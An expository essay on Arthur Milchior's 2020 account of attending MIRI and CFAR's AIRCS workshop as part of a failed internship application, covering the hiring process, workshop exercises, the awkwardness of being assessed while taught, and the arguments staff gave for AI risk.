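# Arthur Milchior's account of an AIRCS workshop and a failed application to MIRI

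## The post, the workshop and the organisations behind it

Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop: How I failed to be recruited at MIRI* (2020) is a blog post about applying for an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and attending a residential workshop as part of the application. Milchior was a logician from France who also programmed. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It invited Milchior to AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a free workshop it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI rejected the application a few days after the workshop. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, where the recruiter, organisers and other attendees replied.

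Milchior's field was logic and automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that read strings one symbol at a time. Milchior's academic home page, whose latest dated item is a conference paper from April 2017, lists a doctoral thesis on first-order logic and on automata that read numbers written in a fixed base, a temporary teaching and research post at a university near Paris, and programming courses taught in OCaml, Java and Ada. By the time of the application, Milchior had no salary and was, by the post's description, a former postdoc "who sometimes programmed" rather than a software engineer. This background was closer to MIRI's needs than it sounds, because OCaml is closely related to Haskell, the language in which MIRI was then writing much of its code.

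The post most probably appeared in January 2020. Milchior mentioned in it that CFAR seemed to have just published its handbook, which CFAR was still planning to publish when it edited its *Progress Report & Future Plans* (2019) on 29 December. MIRI linked to the post in its newsletter of 23 February. Milchior gave no date for the workshop. The application followed a Facebook post of February 2019, and Milchior was already writing in the half-week between the workshop and MIRI's answer. This suggests that the workshop took place in late 2019, but Milchior also admitted to being a slow writer and could have kept a draft for months.

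### Why MIRI wanted programmers

For years MIRI had mostly hired mathematicians. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), explained why it now wanted engineers too. He wrote that some of its researchers had found new lines of work that involved building software to test their intuitions. Previously MIRI had known how to speed up its research only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. Now it believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, and it could somewhat relax its demand that recruits share its taste in research problems very closely.

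The purpose of the work was still what Soares called "deconfusion", getting to where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One theme was a search for new foundations for optimisation, transparent by design, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of many small corrections by which developers train neural networks. Soares warned that anyone who was not excited by MIRI's earlier theoretical results would probably not be excited by the new work either. The reliance on theory also explains why MIRI chose Haskell, a functional language in which programmers build programs by composing mathematical functions. Its strict type system catches many errors before a program runs, and MIRI's researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the branch of logic behind such systems.

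MIRI was also trying to grow, and at the end of 2017 it set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff in two years. A year later, its 2018 fundraising post reported that the staff had grown by two. In its next fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported eight new research staff, with a ninth due to start in February 2020 and bring the research team to 20. It expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021. Buck Shlegeris, who handled Milchior's application, said on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019 that MIRI had made around five engineering hires and that his earlier forecast had been too optimistic by a factor of two.

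Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer whom MIRI did hire, was at Milchior's workshop. MIRI (2018) announced in November of that year that he was joining to help the research team grow and to develop a programming language of his own, which MIRI did not count as part of its core research. Kmett wrote in the comments that he had attended about eight to ten such workshops, partly to learn which ways of talking about AI risk worked on computer scientists and mathematicians.

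It was difficult to find out what a new engineer would do at MIRI. In the same 2018 update, Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them. His reasons included that MIRI was in a hurry and that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. He also said that insights about alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers who worried about this while thinking had been holding back ideas. The first drawback he listed was that MIRI would "have a harder time attracting and evaluating new researchers", since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations and see which ones worked. He expected the drawbacks as a whole to be substantial and promised to work at offsetting this one.

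Applicants could find it hard to learn about MIRI's jobs. Milchior gathered that MIRI's work seemed to involve type theory and category theory, and thought it looked fun, but still had no idea what the job would consist of when the invitation to AIRCS came. Viktoriya (2022), in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, complained that people could learn from Twitter or Reddit, but not from MIRI's careers page, that MIRI was looking for Haskell programmers. A workshop could serve some of the purposes that publications serve for an ordinary research group. After writing about how hard it was to name the alignment problem precisely, Soares invited readers to discuss it in person at AIRCS.

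### CFAR and the house in Bodega Bay

CFAR, the second organiser, also conceded in its 2019 report that it had been "really quite bad at explaining its goals", even to its own staff. It wrote that it aimed to spread particular norms of reasoning among a particular set of people, a much narrower goal than making the general population more rational, which some people had inferred from its name. Since 2018 it had put roughly a third of its staff time into AIRCS. About half of its workshop output over two years went to recruiting and training people for technical safety research, through AIRCS and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a two-week retreat aimed more at mathematicians. Anna Salamon, who taught at Milchior's workshop, was both CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board in late 2018.

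The workshops took place in CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast two hours' drive from Berkeley and half an hour's walk from the Pacific. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page lists the price as zero dollars, which covered lodging, food and travel from anywhere in the world. Most of the staff came from MIRI and CFAR. They recruited largely from groups whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers, and also took mathematicians and physicists. Milchior found that most participants were computer scientists and most of the rest were mathematicians, and knew of an economist who had been invited.

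According to Milchior, sessions ran for an hour and ten minutes, with twenty-minute breaks. The staff split participants into two, three or four groups and repeated each session until everyone had attended, reshuffling the groups as they went. In two other slots, participants could offer activities of their choice. One gave a lecture on category theory and quantum circuits, and others wrote Haskell. Milchior, who in a LessWrong comment mentions co-maintaining the flashcard app AnkiDroid, offered an introduction to the flashcard program Anki, but nobody accepted.

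CFAR described the curriculum as roughly half rationality material and half content about the alignment problem. The second half included forecasting and several researchers' views of where the technical difficulties lie, among them approaches from outside MIRI such as Paul Christiano's. Two exercises from the rest of the programme matter for what follows:

- *Double crux* is a CFAR technique for disagreements. Two people look for a claim that would change both their minds. Suppose one of them wants a city to build a tram line and the other does not, and each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about how many drivers would leave their cars at home. That number is then the thing to argue about, and the tram can wait.
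- *Circling* is a group conversation exercise in which people attend to what they are feeling and thinking at that moment and voice it. Milchior had heard that CFAR did not usually include it in its mainstream workshops, where it worked less well than at AIRCS.

Sources differ on the workshop's length. MIRI's workshop page lists four days, and its 2019 fundraiser lists 4.5. Colm Ó Riain of MIRI gave five days when comparing it with the summer programme, and Milchior counted five nights and four days. These figures probably all describe the same event, with the arrival evening and departure morning counted differently. An organiser replying under Milchior's post gave the group size as about 15 participants, while Milchior gave it as about 20. Both may be right, since the organiser was describing the series and Milchior a single workshop.

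The same organiser wrote that AIRCS had run about nine times a year since February 2018 and had been changing quickly. MIRI counted eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020, but the pandemic stopped the programme. The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, so Milchior attended near the programme's end. As of 2023, MIRI had no active plans for more.

### What the organisers wanted from it

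Milchior's main complaint is about a workshop that was also a job interview, so it matters how far the organisers saw it as a way of hiring. They described its purpose differently in different places.

CFAR described the workshops' purpose most directly, writing in December 2019 that they were "designed to recruit and train programmers for roles doing technical alignment research" and "designed primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs". CFAR added that graduates had also taken jobs at other organisations, and that AIRCS let MIRI get to know candidates better, which CFAR hoped would improve the average quality of hires. MIRI told its donors the same month that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshop series. MIRI also valued AIRCS as an introduction to AI safety for talented outsiders and as further training for people who had been thinking about the subject for years.

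MIRI's workshop page gave the goal as "a gathering place for discussion" and an introduction to some thinking tools for people interested in reasoning about AI risk. The description of the workshop did not mention hiring, but the application form asked for GitHub and LinkedIn profiles and the applicant's background in computer science and AI safety. A recruiter would ask for this information, though an organiser choosing participants for a technical workshop might too.

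In a comment under Milchior's post, Salamon wrote that AIRCS "is not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that!" She listed several "good and intended outcomes" for participants. Some would go straight to MIRI. Others would attend several workshops over months or years while they got to know the field, or would do safety research elsewhere, and some would find that the field did not suit them. She called the programme a long-term investment in the number of computer scientists and mathematicians with some background in AI safety.

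These statements are compatible, but "primarily" is stronger than "partly", and the audiences help to explain the difference. CFAR and MIRI were asking donors for money, so they had reason to stress that the workshops produced researchers. Salamon was answering someone whom MIRI had just rejected, in front of other possible participants, which gave her reason to stress the workshops' other purposes. The donor documents deserve more weight on this point. CFAR's report put recruitment first, and CFAR published it before Milchior's post, when it had no complaint to answer. Milchior himself wrote in the post that AIRCS was not only a recruiting exercise.

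### A personal account

Milchior began the post before MIRI's answer arrived, hoping to write as much as possible while still "objective" (the quotation marks are Milchior's), and finished it afterwards. Milchior warns at the start that the rejection probably had a drastic effect on the account, if only because someone who had got the internship would have felt less free to describe things. Further down, Milchior adds that other participants may have seen the workshop quite differently, since most of them were not there so that MIRI could decide whether to hire them.

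Milchior intended the post as something an applicant would have liked to read before applying to MIRI or attending AIRCS, not as a complaint, and was a little disappointed that the first comments all came from staff and people close to them. Milchior had four goals for the trip, and judged that enjoying California and its rationalist community had mostly succeeded and that understanding why people thought AI risk was so high had partly succeeded. Milchior did not get the internship or find out what one could do for AI safety.

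Milchior gave names only for things said in public and kept private conversations anonymous, so he attributes several of the more striking remarks to "a staff member" or "another researcher". This is considerate to them, but it makes the post harder to check because readers cannot ask them what they said.

Milchior did not show the draft to any of the organisers before publishing it. Shlegeris wrote a long reply, which he let Milchior review before posting, objecting that the post somewhat misinterpreted what various people had said. Milchior agreed that this was likely after several intense days and added a link to the reply at the top, but declined to correct the text, explaining that it was an honest record of how the workshop had felt and that misunderstandings were part of the event. After one of the speakers corrected the account of his talk, Milchior admitted in a later comment to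 becoming frightened by how many things the post had misremembered. The post is therefore much better evidence of what the workshop was like for Milchior than of anyone else's exact words, and it should be read with the replies. MIRI's newsletter presented it that way, describing it as a logician's first-hand review of the workshop and application process and pointing readers to the discussion with MIRI and CFAR staff.

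## The application, and being assessed while being taught

Milchior's application began with a Facebook post in February 2019, in which MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, shared a message from Buck Shlegeris. Yudkowsky's fiction and essays had led Milchior to the institute. Shlegeris wanted every software engineer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Milchior admits to not quite belonging to that movement and to not knowing how a logician could help. Milchior planned to apply anyway and let MIRI decide.

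Shlegeris's message required only that applicants could picture themselves in the job. MIRI had earlier asked for more commitment. *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (2017) advertised for engineers "passionate about MIRI's mission", who would start as paid interns and might later join the staff. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares addressed people who already thought that becoming less confused was a sane approach to alignment. Milchior could picture himself in the job, and reasoned that even a one per cent chance that the work mattered would make it far better than most other jobs on offer.

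### From the quiz to the rejection

The first step was a quiz from Triplebyte, a company that screened programmers for employers. Milchior found it extremely easy and was unsure of at most two questions. A good score did not guarantee an interview. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), another applicant reported passing the quiz "particularly well" in February 2020, after which Shlegeris declined to go further.

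Milchior then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher, evidently Shlegeris, since Milchior later mentions having told "the recruiter" the same things at this stage. In the first call Milchior said, "I am not even convinced that MIRI's work is important." Milchior argued that MIRI depends on donations, so it has a strong incentive to be persuasive whether or not its beliefs are true. The best evidence that the work mattered was therefore that the founders had believed in it at the start, when it was not clear that anyone would ever pay for it. Milchior expected this to end the application, but the interviewer seemed fine with it.

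The second call covered programming and theory and included a short coding exercise, which Milchior solved. When asked about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, Milchior described a feature of Haskell and OCaml that, according to a friend, had only its name in common with the right answer. For another problem, Milchior proposed a correct data structure and knew how fast it was, but could not prove its speed during the call.

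Shlegeris then told Milchior that MIRI wanted to meet him at an AIRCS workshop before deciding, and that there would also be a two-day programming test. Milchior did not see why MIRI would invite someone who might still fail the test, when it could save money by waiting for the result, but he never asked because he was happy to have a free trip to California. Shlegeris explained in the comments that he had thought Milchior very likely to do well on the test, which he did. Waiting saves much money only when the candidate has a fair chance of failing. AIRCS was also meant to do more than select staff, so MIRI would not necessarily have wasted the place on someone who failed.

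The test offered a choice of two tasks and allowed 14 hours, spread over two days. Milchior chose the one that seemed less interesting, because the other would have needed a week of reading first. MIRI paid for all of the time, which Milchior had never seen an employer do. Looking for work in France had cost Milchior hundreds of euros in travel to interviews. The post does not give the rate, but two hours' pay was more than a French PhD student earns in a day, so the whole test paid more than such a student earns in seven days. Shlegeris called paying for trial work good practice, and added that the work was unusually difficult and the rate was lower than a Bay Area contractor would get.

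Some AI research organisations now have similar steps. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* describes a paid assessment of five to ten hours, which is graded anonymously. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists take-home tests and an in-person work trial among the steps its candidates may face. A grader can judge code without knowing who wrote it, but MIRI's last step could not be anonymous because the assessors and applicants spent four days in the same house.

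The workshop took place about a month after the test. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI had talked it over and did not want to move forward "right now".

### Why the workshop was hard to enjoy

Milchior's central complaint is that the workshop asked participants for candour while MIRI was deciding whether to hire one of them. This first came up in circling, which took place in small groups on the first two days and in a long session with everybody on the third. As Milchior understood it, participants were supposed to be as honest as possible about their feelings, which is "extremely awkward" for a job candidate. Shlegeris objected that this was "a pretty bad description of what circling is", and was sad that it had come across that way. But even if circling only invites people to voice what they notice in themselves, a candidate who mostly notices anxiety about the job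 still has to decide whether to mention it.

The classes on CFAR's techniques raised the same difficulty more sharply. Participants practised each technique on a problem of their own, either about AI or about their lives. Milchior chose personal problems, not knowing how to begin thinking about AI ones. The biggest was the need for a salary, and others, such as finding a town to live in, depended on it. The staff member teaching the technique and helping with these problems might later give MIRI an opinion of Milchior, and so might influence whether MIRI offered the job that would provide a salary.

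This fear was reasonable. Shlegeris wrote that he had to confer with his coworkers before deciding, though he did not say which ones. He also taught at the workshop, so at least one teacher was involved in the decision. On the last day the staff asked everyone to fill in a feedback form, so Milchior had to rate part of his own application process before learning the result.

Milchior first raised the problem privately with someone from MIRI, who said that the workshop was not a job interview and that Milchior should treat it as a place to socialise and perhaps network. Milchior believed that the staff were sincere and that nobody was taking notes, but replied in the post that an event can be a job interview even if its organisers don't think of it as one. Shlegeris settled this point in Milchior's favour by confirming that the workshop "made the difference" to whether MIRI wanted to make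 an offer at that time. He thought this was "totally reasonable", and it may well have been, but the staff member's advice was still misleading, however kindly meant, because a candidate who followed it would have relaxed during the most important part of the application.

Milchior did hold some things back. Late in the workshop, Milchior still did not know what a developer would do at MIRI. When talking to staff about what one could do for AI safety, Milchior did not ask why MIRI wanted developers, because by then the question seemed in bad taste. After one talk, Milchior also kept quiet about a basic objection, mainly because it was hard to put into words, but also because raising it would probably not have helped the application. Holding back was bad for MIRI too, since it was using the workshop to find out how Milchior thought.

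The effect had limits, since Milchior openly expressed doubts about the danger from AI throughout the workshop and later said that the feedback form had already included most of the post's remarks about AIRCS. The form therefore worked in this case, perhaps because Milchior was by then fairly sure of being turned down.

The weakest of Milchior's criticisms concerns the last night, when Shlegeris and other MIRI staff talked by the fire, in front of participants, about how much they liked recruiting. They said it let them work with extremely interesting people, but that such people were hard to find. Milchior found this awkward but could not explain why. Shlegeris commented that he did not quite understand the complaint either, though he agreed that it is awkward for people to attend events alongside those who may hire them. Another commenter suggested that the staff had accidentally implied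 that the people they rejected were not interesting. That is plausible, but Milchior never confirmed it.

### Shlegeris's reasons

Shlegeris described Milchior as "a really smart, good programmer" who had less background in AI safety than many of the people he considered for MIRI. Because of this, his best guess before the workshop was that Milchior would not immediately be a good fit, but he invited him anyway because it would be "really cool" if it worked out. At the workshop he concluded that his guess had been right, and he told Milchior he hoped they would stay in touch.

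Milchior had come to a similar explanation before reading this, though MIRI had not said exactly why it rejected the application. Milchior had contributed less to discussions than other participants and had kept saying that the risk seemed lower than the staff believed. One staff member had said that Milchior's questions showed a failure to understand the risks. Shlegeris mentioned only a lack of background, while Milchior thought that disagreement had counted too. Shlegeris's reply doesn't rule that out, and disagreement can be hard to tell apart from a lack of background in conversation, since a newcomer may raise an objection because they haven't read the standard answer to it.

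His remarks on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019 help explain why background mattered so much. He said MIRI had little management and its engineers had to make many of their own decisions about what to work on, so they needed a good understanding of the whole project. He had also become more selective about whether people would do well in such a self-directed setting. A coding test reveals little about either, and he had become more willing to spend time getting to know candidates before offering them a full-time job.

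Milchior was puzzled that MIRI had considered the application at all, because Shlegeris had known since the first call about the doubts and how little Milchior had read. The decision makes sense as a gamble, since someone who has read little can learn quickly, and four days of discussion would give some idea of how quickly. But if Shlegeris already thought the answer would probably be no, he could have said so before Milchior flew to California.

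Milchior replied that it would have helped to know about the guess beforehand, and did not recall hearing it. Most employers would want relevant background, but MIRI seemed so unusual that it might mainly have been looking for developers who wanted to work with rationalists and could learn the rest on the job. Milchior suspected an "illusion of transparency", the tendency to overestimate how clearly other people can see what one knows or thinks. Shlegeris had written that he tried to be as upfront and accurate as he could and was unusually transparent with applicants. Both may be right, because a recruiter can answer every question honestly and still leave out something that seems obvious to him. Milchior accepted part of the blame for not having asked.

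### Comments from Ben Pace and Edward Kmett

One long comment defended the process. Kmett calls its writer Ben, almost certainly Ben Pace, who worked on the LessWrong site. Pace was glad that MIRI paid for trial work, and he thought it better to look for people with interesting ways of thinking than to hire only those who agreed. He thought the workshop was a good way to do this because both sides could withhold judgement for as long as possible and learn more about each other than in a two-hour interview or a coding project.

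Pace was sorry about the stress. He had often felt something similar at rationalist gatherings in the Bay Area and effective altruist gatherings around the world, where people try to ignore how much a social event can affect their chances of being hired. He did not think MIRI was worse than other organisations in this respect, and he was "honestly not sure what to do about it". He thought it had affected Milchior more than it affects the median participant, who he believed has a strongly positive experience overall. That may be true, but the median participant was probably not unemployed and waiting for MIRI's answer.

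Pace made a good case for spending several days with a candidate, but he did not explain why those days should include exercises about the candidate's feelings and personal problems. An in-person work trial also gives both sides time to get to know each other, and the candidate can talk about the work.

Pace's main example was Kmett, whom he expected MIRI's leaders to be very excited to have around whether or not Kmett thought their project terribly important. Milchior remembered Kmett giving a different account at the workshop but would not repeat a private conversation. Kmett then joined the discussion and said that Pace was close to the truth. He said he looked for obstacles in the research around MIRI's work and tried to remove them, and sometimes helped with an internal project close to his expertise. He stayed at the edges partly because some of his own projects needed outside feedback,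 which he could not get by working in private. He had enjoyed the arrangement over about 16 months, and Soares had given him a lot of freedom.

Kmett's case does not support Pace's argument as well as Pace hoped. Kmett also wrote that he had been "internalizing MIRI's goals", which Milchior had not done, and he already had a reputation among functional programmers that few applicants could match. But he wrote that Milchior's expertise in logic and automata theory was exactly what he had needed at that moment, and that he was sorry the recruitment had not gone forward. Milchior would have loved to work with him but gathered that Kmett already had an assistant.

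### What the two sides agree on

Milchior and Shlegeris agree on most of the important points. Both say that MIRI paid for the programming task, that the workshop decided the outcome and that it is awkward to attend such an event as a candidate. Only Shlegeris says that the task went well. He is also the only source for the guess he says he made before the workshop, but he had little reason to make up a guess that would lead readers to ask why he hadn't shared it.

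Several other points rely on memory. The person who told Milchior not to think of the workshop as an interview is anonymous, and nobody in the comments confirmed or denied the conversation. Shlegeris and Milchior describe the purpose of circling differently. Their memories also differ on whether Shlegeris gave a warning, which affects how to judge the first of Milchior's two proposals.

### A warning or an earlier answer

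Milchior made both proposals to Shlegeris during a trip to the beach, after finally finding the courage to say how hard it was to handle a workshop that was also a job interview. By Milchior's account, Shlegeris saw how circles could be a problem but said there was nothing he could do.

The first proposal was to warn candidates that parts of the workshop would be awkward for them, and that they would have to cope because everyone attended the same one. Shlegeris replied in the comments that he thought he did mention this, and was somewhat surprised that it had surprised Milchior. Milchior allowed that Shlegeris might have mentioned it, and that the warning might have been forgotten or not taken seriously enough. Either way, it did not work in this case. Putting a few sentences in the written invitation would have taken MIRI almost no effort, and nobody would have had to remember a spoken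 warning. Candidates could then decide in advance which personal problems they were willing to discuss, although they would still be discussing them in front of people who might influence the decision.

A better warning would have included Shlegeris's guess, which he could easily have made after talking to Milchior for two hours. The programme's later application form, *Apply*, requires applicants to say what they have read or done in AI safety, so MIRI would have had the same information about them before any workshop. But some candidates would stay at home if they knew their chances were poor, and MIRI would lose the few who might have surprised it. Milchior would probably have come anyway, because he wanted to see California and meet rationalists.

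The second proposal was to give candidates an answer earlier, which would have removed the conflict. Milchior told Shlegeris that even a definite no would have made the workshop nicer, but immediately added that this was not a request. Milchior later admitted that the disclaimer was dishonest. Milchior did want to know, but feared that asking would lower the chance of an offer. Milchior suggests in the post that MIRI might have been afraid that angry rejected candidates would damage the house. Shlegeris said he had not been worried about that and had needed to talk to his colleagues first.

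An earlier answer would have had greater drawbacks than a warning, and Milchior would have borne much of the harm. MIRI meant to base its decision on the workshop. Without it, Shlegeris had only his guess, which was no, so Milchior would have had a more comfortable week but lost his one real chance of an internship. MIRI could have softened this by rejecting the application first, inviting Milchior as an ordinary participant and offering to reconsider later. Some tension would probably have remained, since anyone who still hoped for a job would have known that the staff might change their minds.

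MIRI could also have excluded the staff who led circles and taught using personal problems from the hiring discussion. Candidates could then have spoken freely to those staff, and the workshop could still have served as evidence. But MIRI would have lost the impressions of some of the staff who knew the candidates best. Neither Milchior nor Shlegeris discussed this option. Salamon wrote that she wondered whether the organisers would eventually find a better format, and that they kept making small adjustments in response to feedback, but she did not say what they might change.

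## The teaching, and the case made for AI risk

Some of Milchior's complaints were about the teaching and had nothing to do with being a candidate. Two of the four goals listed in *AIRCS Workshop* were to find out what people could do to advance AI safety and to understand why anyone thought the risk was so high. Milchior never achieved the first and only partly achieved the second. A participant might reasonably expect a workshop on AI risk to explain both.

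### Techniques and circles

Much of the workshop was not about AI. Milchior lists classes on bucketing, the inner simulator, world models, question substitution, double crux and focusing, and refers readers to CFAR for explanations. Bucketing is the mistake of treating two questions as one, so that a new answer to one seems to force a new answer to the other. The inner simulator class starts from the idea that people's beliefs are what they expect to see happen, which may differ from what they say they believe. Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, explained that people first hearing about AI and the long-term future often have only "random stuck nonsense intuitions". CFAR built classes like these partly to help them think about subjects where they cannot just copy their neighbours.

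The techniques had more to do with AI than Milchior could see. But he did not know how to start on an AI problem, so he practised on personal ones, and the teachers usually ran out of time before they had helped everyone. A newcomer could therefore finish the classes without ever applying a technique to AI.

Milchior also found it strange that CFAR used its techniques only for AI, when people trying to grasp global warming, poverty or slavery might need the same help. Milchior was partly mistaken, since CFAR also taught the techniques at its ordinary workshops, where people used them to think about jobs and relationships.

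Circling is harder to defend. The staff told participants that they would not really learn what it was, because all circles are different, just as someone could hear many pieces of music and find nothing in common between them. Milchior wanted to know its purpose and how anyone could tell whether they had done it correctly. He guessed that it trained people to put feelings into words and to think about their own thinking. It did not feel new to him, because he already did this when blogging and when talking to a partner. But he acknowledged that he might have missed the point and done something familiar instead. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI.

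Shlegeris replied that Milchior had misdescribed circling, but he said only what it is not, and neither he nor Salamon explained its purpose in the comments. Circling took up three sessions in four days, so participants could fairly ask for a reason, even though an exercise can be worthwhile without a test of success. There is a possible reason in Salamon's essay, though she does not mention circling there. Many people had told her that AI risk was only abstract to them, and then burst into tears or showed some other strong emotion when she asked certain questions. An organiser who has seen this often might well want people to practise noticing their feelings.

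Milchior heard other reasons for the broad programme during the workshop. One was that the field needs "a really big surface", a metaphor from chemistry, because useful ideas may come from subjects that nobody has yet connected with AI safety. Another was that alumni would form a reserve if the field suddenly needed many people, an idea that struck Milchior as "a little bit Terminator-ish".

The sessions on AI were mostly "pretty high level". The participants ranged from someone doing a PhD related to AI safety to people who had come out of curiosity, and the staff pitched the sessions so that everyone could follow. Milchior found the small talk often far more technical than the classes. Shlegeris had called the workshops "slightly badly named" in November 2019. After the last lecture, Milchior still did not know what one could do about alignment, so he asked. A staff member told him to read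 about the open problems on AI alignment forums and write down any ideas, which he could have done from France. MIRI's secrecy probably made a better answer difficult, because its staff could not describe most of their own work as an example.

### The caution about frightening people

Milchior gathered that many people panic once they really understand the risk, and that this was why Salamon had told participants not to talk about AI safety to people who hadn't shown that they wanted to hear about it. When he asked for details, she said mentioning the words was fine. He took this to mean that one could also pass on a book, with a warning to read it only when ready. But he thought people who have never had an anxiety attack can't really know whether they are ready.

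Shlegeris called this "a substantial misunderstanding". Salamon wrote that neither she nor AIRCS asked anyone to follow such a rule. She usually follows a similar one herself, with exceptions, and often explains her caution to people who ask whether they should spread the word. She tries to give people enough "space" to take in a difficult topic at their own pace. Milchior answered that he had understood it as a common rule, not a rule of the workshop, and compared it to not showing pictures of slaughterhouses to people who have not chosen to look. They have little left to disagree about, since Salamon described a personal habit that someone heard about from a teacher and took as guidance.

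This caution matters more for its effect on the teaching. Milchior asked why there was no lecture on how soon AGI might come. A MIRI researcher was unwilling to give one because it would have meant telling a whole group "why we're all going to die in the next few decades". Milchior sympathised, but thought that this was "kind of the point of being there". He was right, because Salamon's habit protects people who have not asked, and the participants had asked by travelling to a workshop called AI Risk for Computer Scientists.

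In an essay published on 16 January 2020, Salamon explained the worry behind the caution. Over 12 years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were starting to take seriously the idea that AI might transform everything. She thought that this often disrupts a person more than losing a childhood religion does. People who lose their faith may be unsure for a while why they should get out of bed or care about their friends, because their reasons had been tied to God. Similarly, people who conclude that the whole future is at stake may wonder whether they can still buy a hot cocoa, enjoy the beach or study mathematics for fun. Salamon relied on her own conversations and did not say how many of these people had trouble. Kaj Sotala replied under the essay that he recognised most of the disruptions from his own life. He traced them to older feelings of guilt and worthlessness, and suspected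 that they would have been milder without those feelings.

The essay's title refers to a different danger, which comes from teaching itself. Salamon calls a puzzle "reality-revealing" if working on it helps people see more of the world, as when a child learns to whittle a stick. A "reality-masking" puzzle rewards them for hiding part of the world from themselves. As a maths tutor, she realised after some months that she had unconsciously learned to cue her students into acting as if her words made sense. She thought CFAR had a similar problem. While helping people think about AI, its teachers had sometimes weakened habits that protect people from nonsense, such as distrusting absurd-sounding claims or admitting that they don't know something.

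Milchior kept those habits and argued with the staff, but he did not voice his main objection to one talk. Teachers may not be able to tell whether a quiet listener has been persuaded.

### Why at least two per cent?

Milchior agreed that an unaligned AI would be extremely dangerous, and that the careers of a hundred researchers would be well spent if there were even a two per cent chance of every life being destroyed in the next century. The question he asked most often was why the staff believed the chance was at least two per cent.

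This is a low threshold, as Milchior knew. The chance of such a catastrophe is the chance that someone builds AGI within the century, multiplied by the chance that the AGI then kills everyone. Someone who puts the second chance at one half reaches the threshold with only a four per cent chance of AGI, and someone who puts it at one tenth reaches it with 20 per cent. Milchior seems to have had little doubt that an AGI would kill everyone. In a footnote he says MIRI will probably not save the world, because either someone will build an unaligned AGI without listening to MIRI or AGI is impossible. The disagreement was therefore mostly about whether AGI would come at all, and the answers he reports all address that. His question also assumed that the hundred researchers could reduce the risk, which was the other thing he had come to find out.

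One person had followed the recent progress of machine learning and thought that AGI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away, and therefore imminent. But the date also depends on how often breakthroughs happen. Ten would take 20 years at one every two years, or a century at one a decade. It is also hard to know how many breakthroughs remain. Milchior replied that he could not be convinced in the same way, because he had not followed the field's progress.

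Another answer was that progress was so fast that AGI was bound to arrive. Milchior accepted that progress was fast but not that AGI must follow. He wrote that if AGI lies at aleph_0, even exponential progress will never reach it. He called aleph_0 "the smallest uncountable ordinal", which is wrong. It is the smallest infinite cardinal, the size of the set of whole numbers, and it is countable. The error doesn't affect his argument, which only needs an infinite target.

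The real problem is that by placing AGI at aleph_0, an infinite target, Milchior assumed what he needed to show, that AGI was out of reach. A quantity that starts at *A* and doubles every *d* years reaches any finite target *T* after *d* × log₂(*T*/*A*) years. With a doubling every two years, a millionfold gap closes in about 40 years and a billionfold gap in about 60. The target is probably finite, because the human brain is finite and already has general intelligence. Milchior would have had a better argument if he had questioned the growth curve. Growth that levels off can stay below a finite target forever, and growth in one thing, such as computing speed, may not bring AGI any closer. He may have meant something like this, since he went on to argue that AGI might need fundamental breakthroughs.

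Shlegeris gave a fuller answer to Stanford students on 19 January 2020, which he published as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020). He began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1960, that gave AGI a 1 in 62 chance of arriving in the next year. He put the chance over the next 50 years at around 40 per cent, though the formula gives 45. When a student asked how this argument differed from one about anything else, Shlegeris took the example of summoning demons and answered that people had been trying to do that for about 5,000 years. But the rule alone cannot make the case for AI risk, because even after 5,000 years of failure it gives a two per cent chance of summoning a demon within the next century, which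 is Milchior's threshold.

Shlegeris found another argument more compelling. He guessed that about ten times as many smart 18-year-olds wanted to work towards AGI as a decade earlier. If AGI comes from their work, the past 60 years are a poor guide to the next 50. He was about 70 per cent confident of AGI within 50 years. At that probability, the risk of catastrophe exceeds two per cent if only three in a hundred futures with AGI by then end in one. He also listed his argument's weak points, which might have suited Milchior better than a confident one-line answer.

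### A worm, a brain and the whole of evolution

Staff also told Milchior that even if AI research stalled, people would reach AGI once they knew how to model and simulate a brain. One of the workshop's talks gave a reason to doubt that this would happen soon. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, described a failed attempt to model the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons, compared with tens of billions in a human brain. As Milchior understood it, technical constraints had stopped the project, and nobody was interested in developing the technology to overcome them. Shlegeris told the Stanford students that he did not expect anyone to emulate a whole human brain within 20 years, and that scanning it was the hardest part because, for example, putting a radio transmitter on every neuron would set the brain on fire.

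Milchior ended his summary of the worm talk with the remark that it was good that nobody had succeeded, since Dalrymple had done the work before learning about AI safety. Dalrymple replied that he had never believed this and wished more neuroscientists were working on the problem. He had meant only that he now felt less compelled to work on it himself than to do research closer to AI safety. He considered such work "weakly good" for safety, because it might help people interpret how neural systems make decisions. Milchior remembered asking about this and hearing the opposite, but accepted that his memory was probably wrong.

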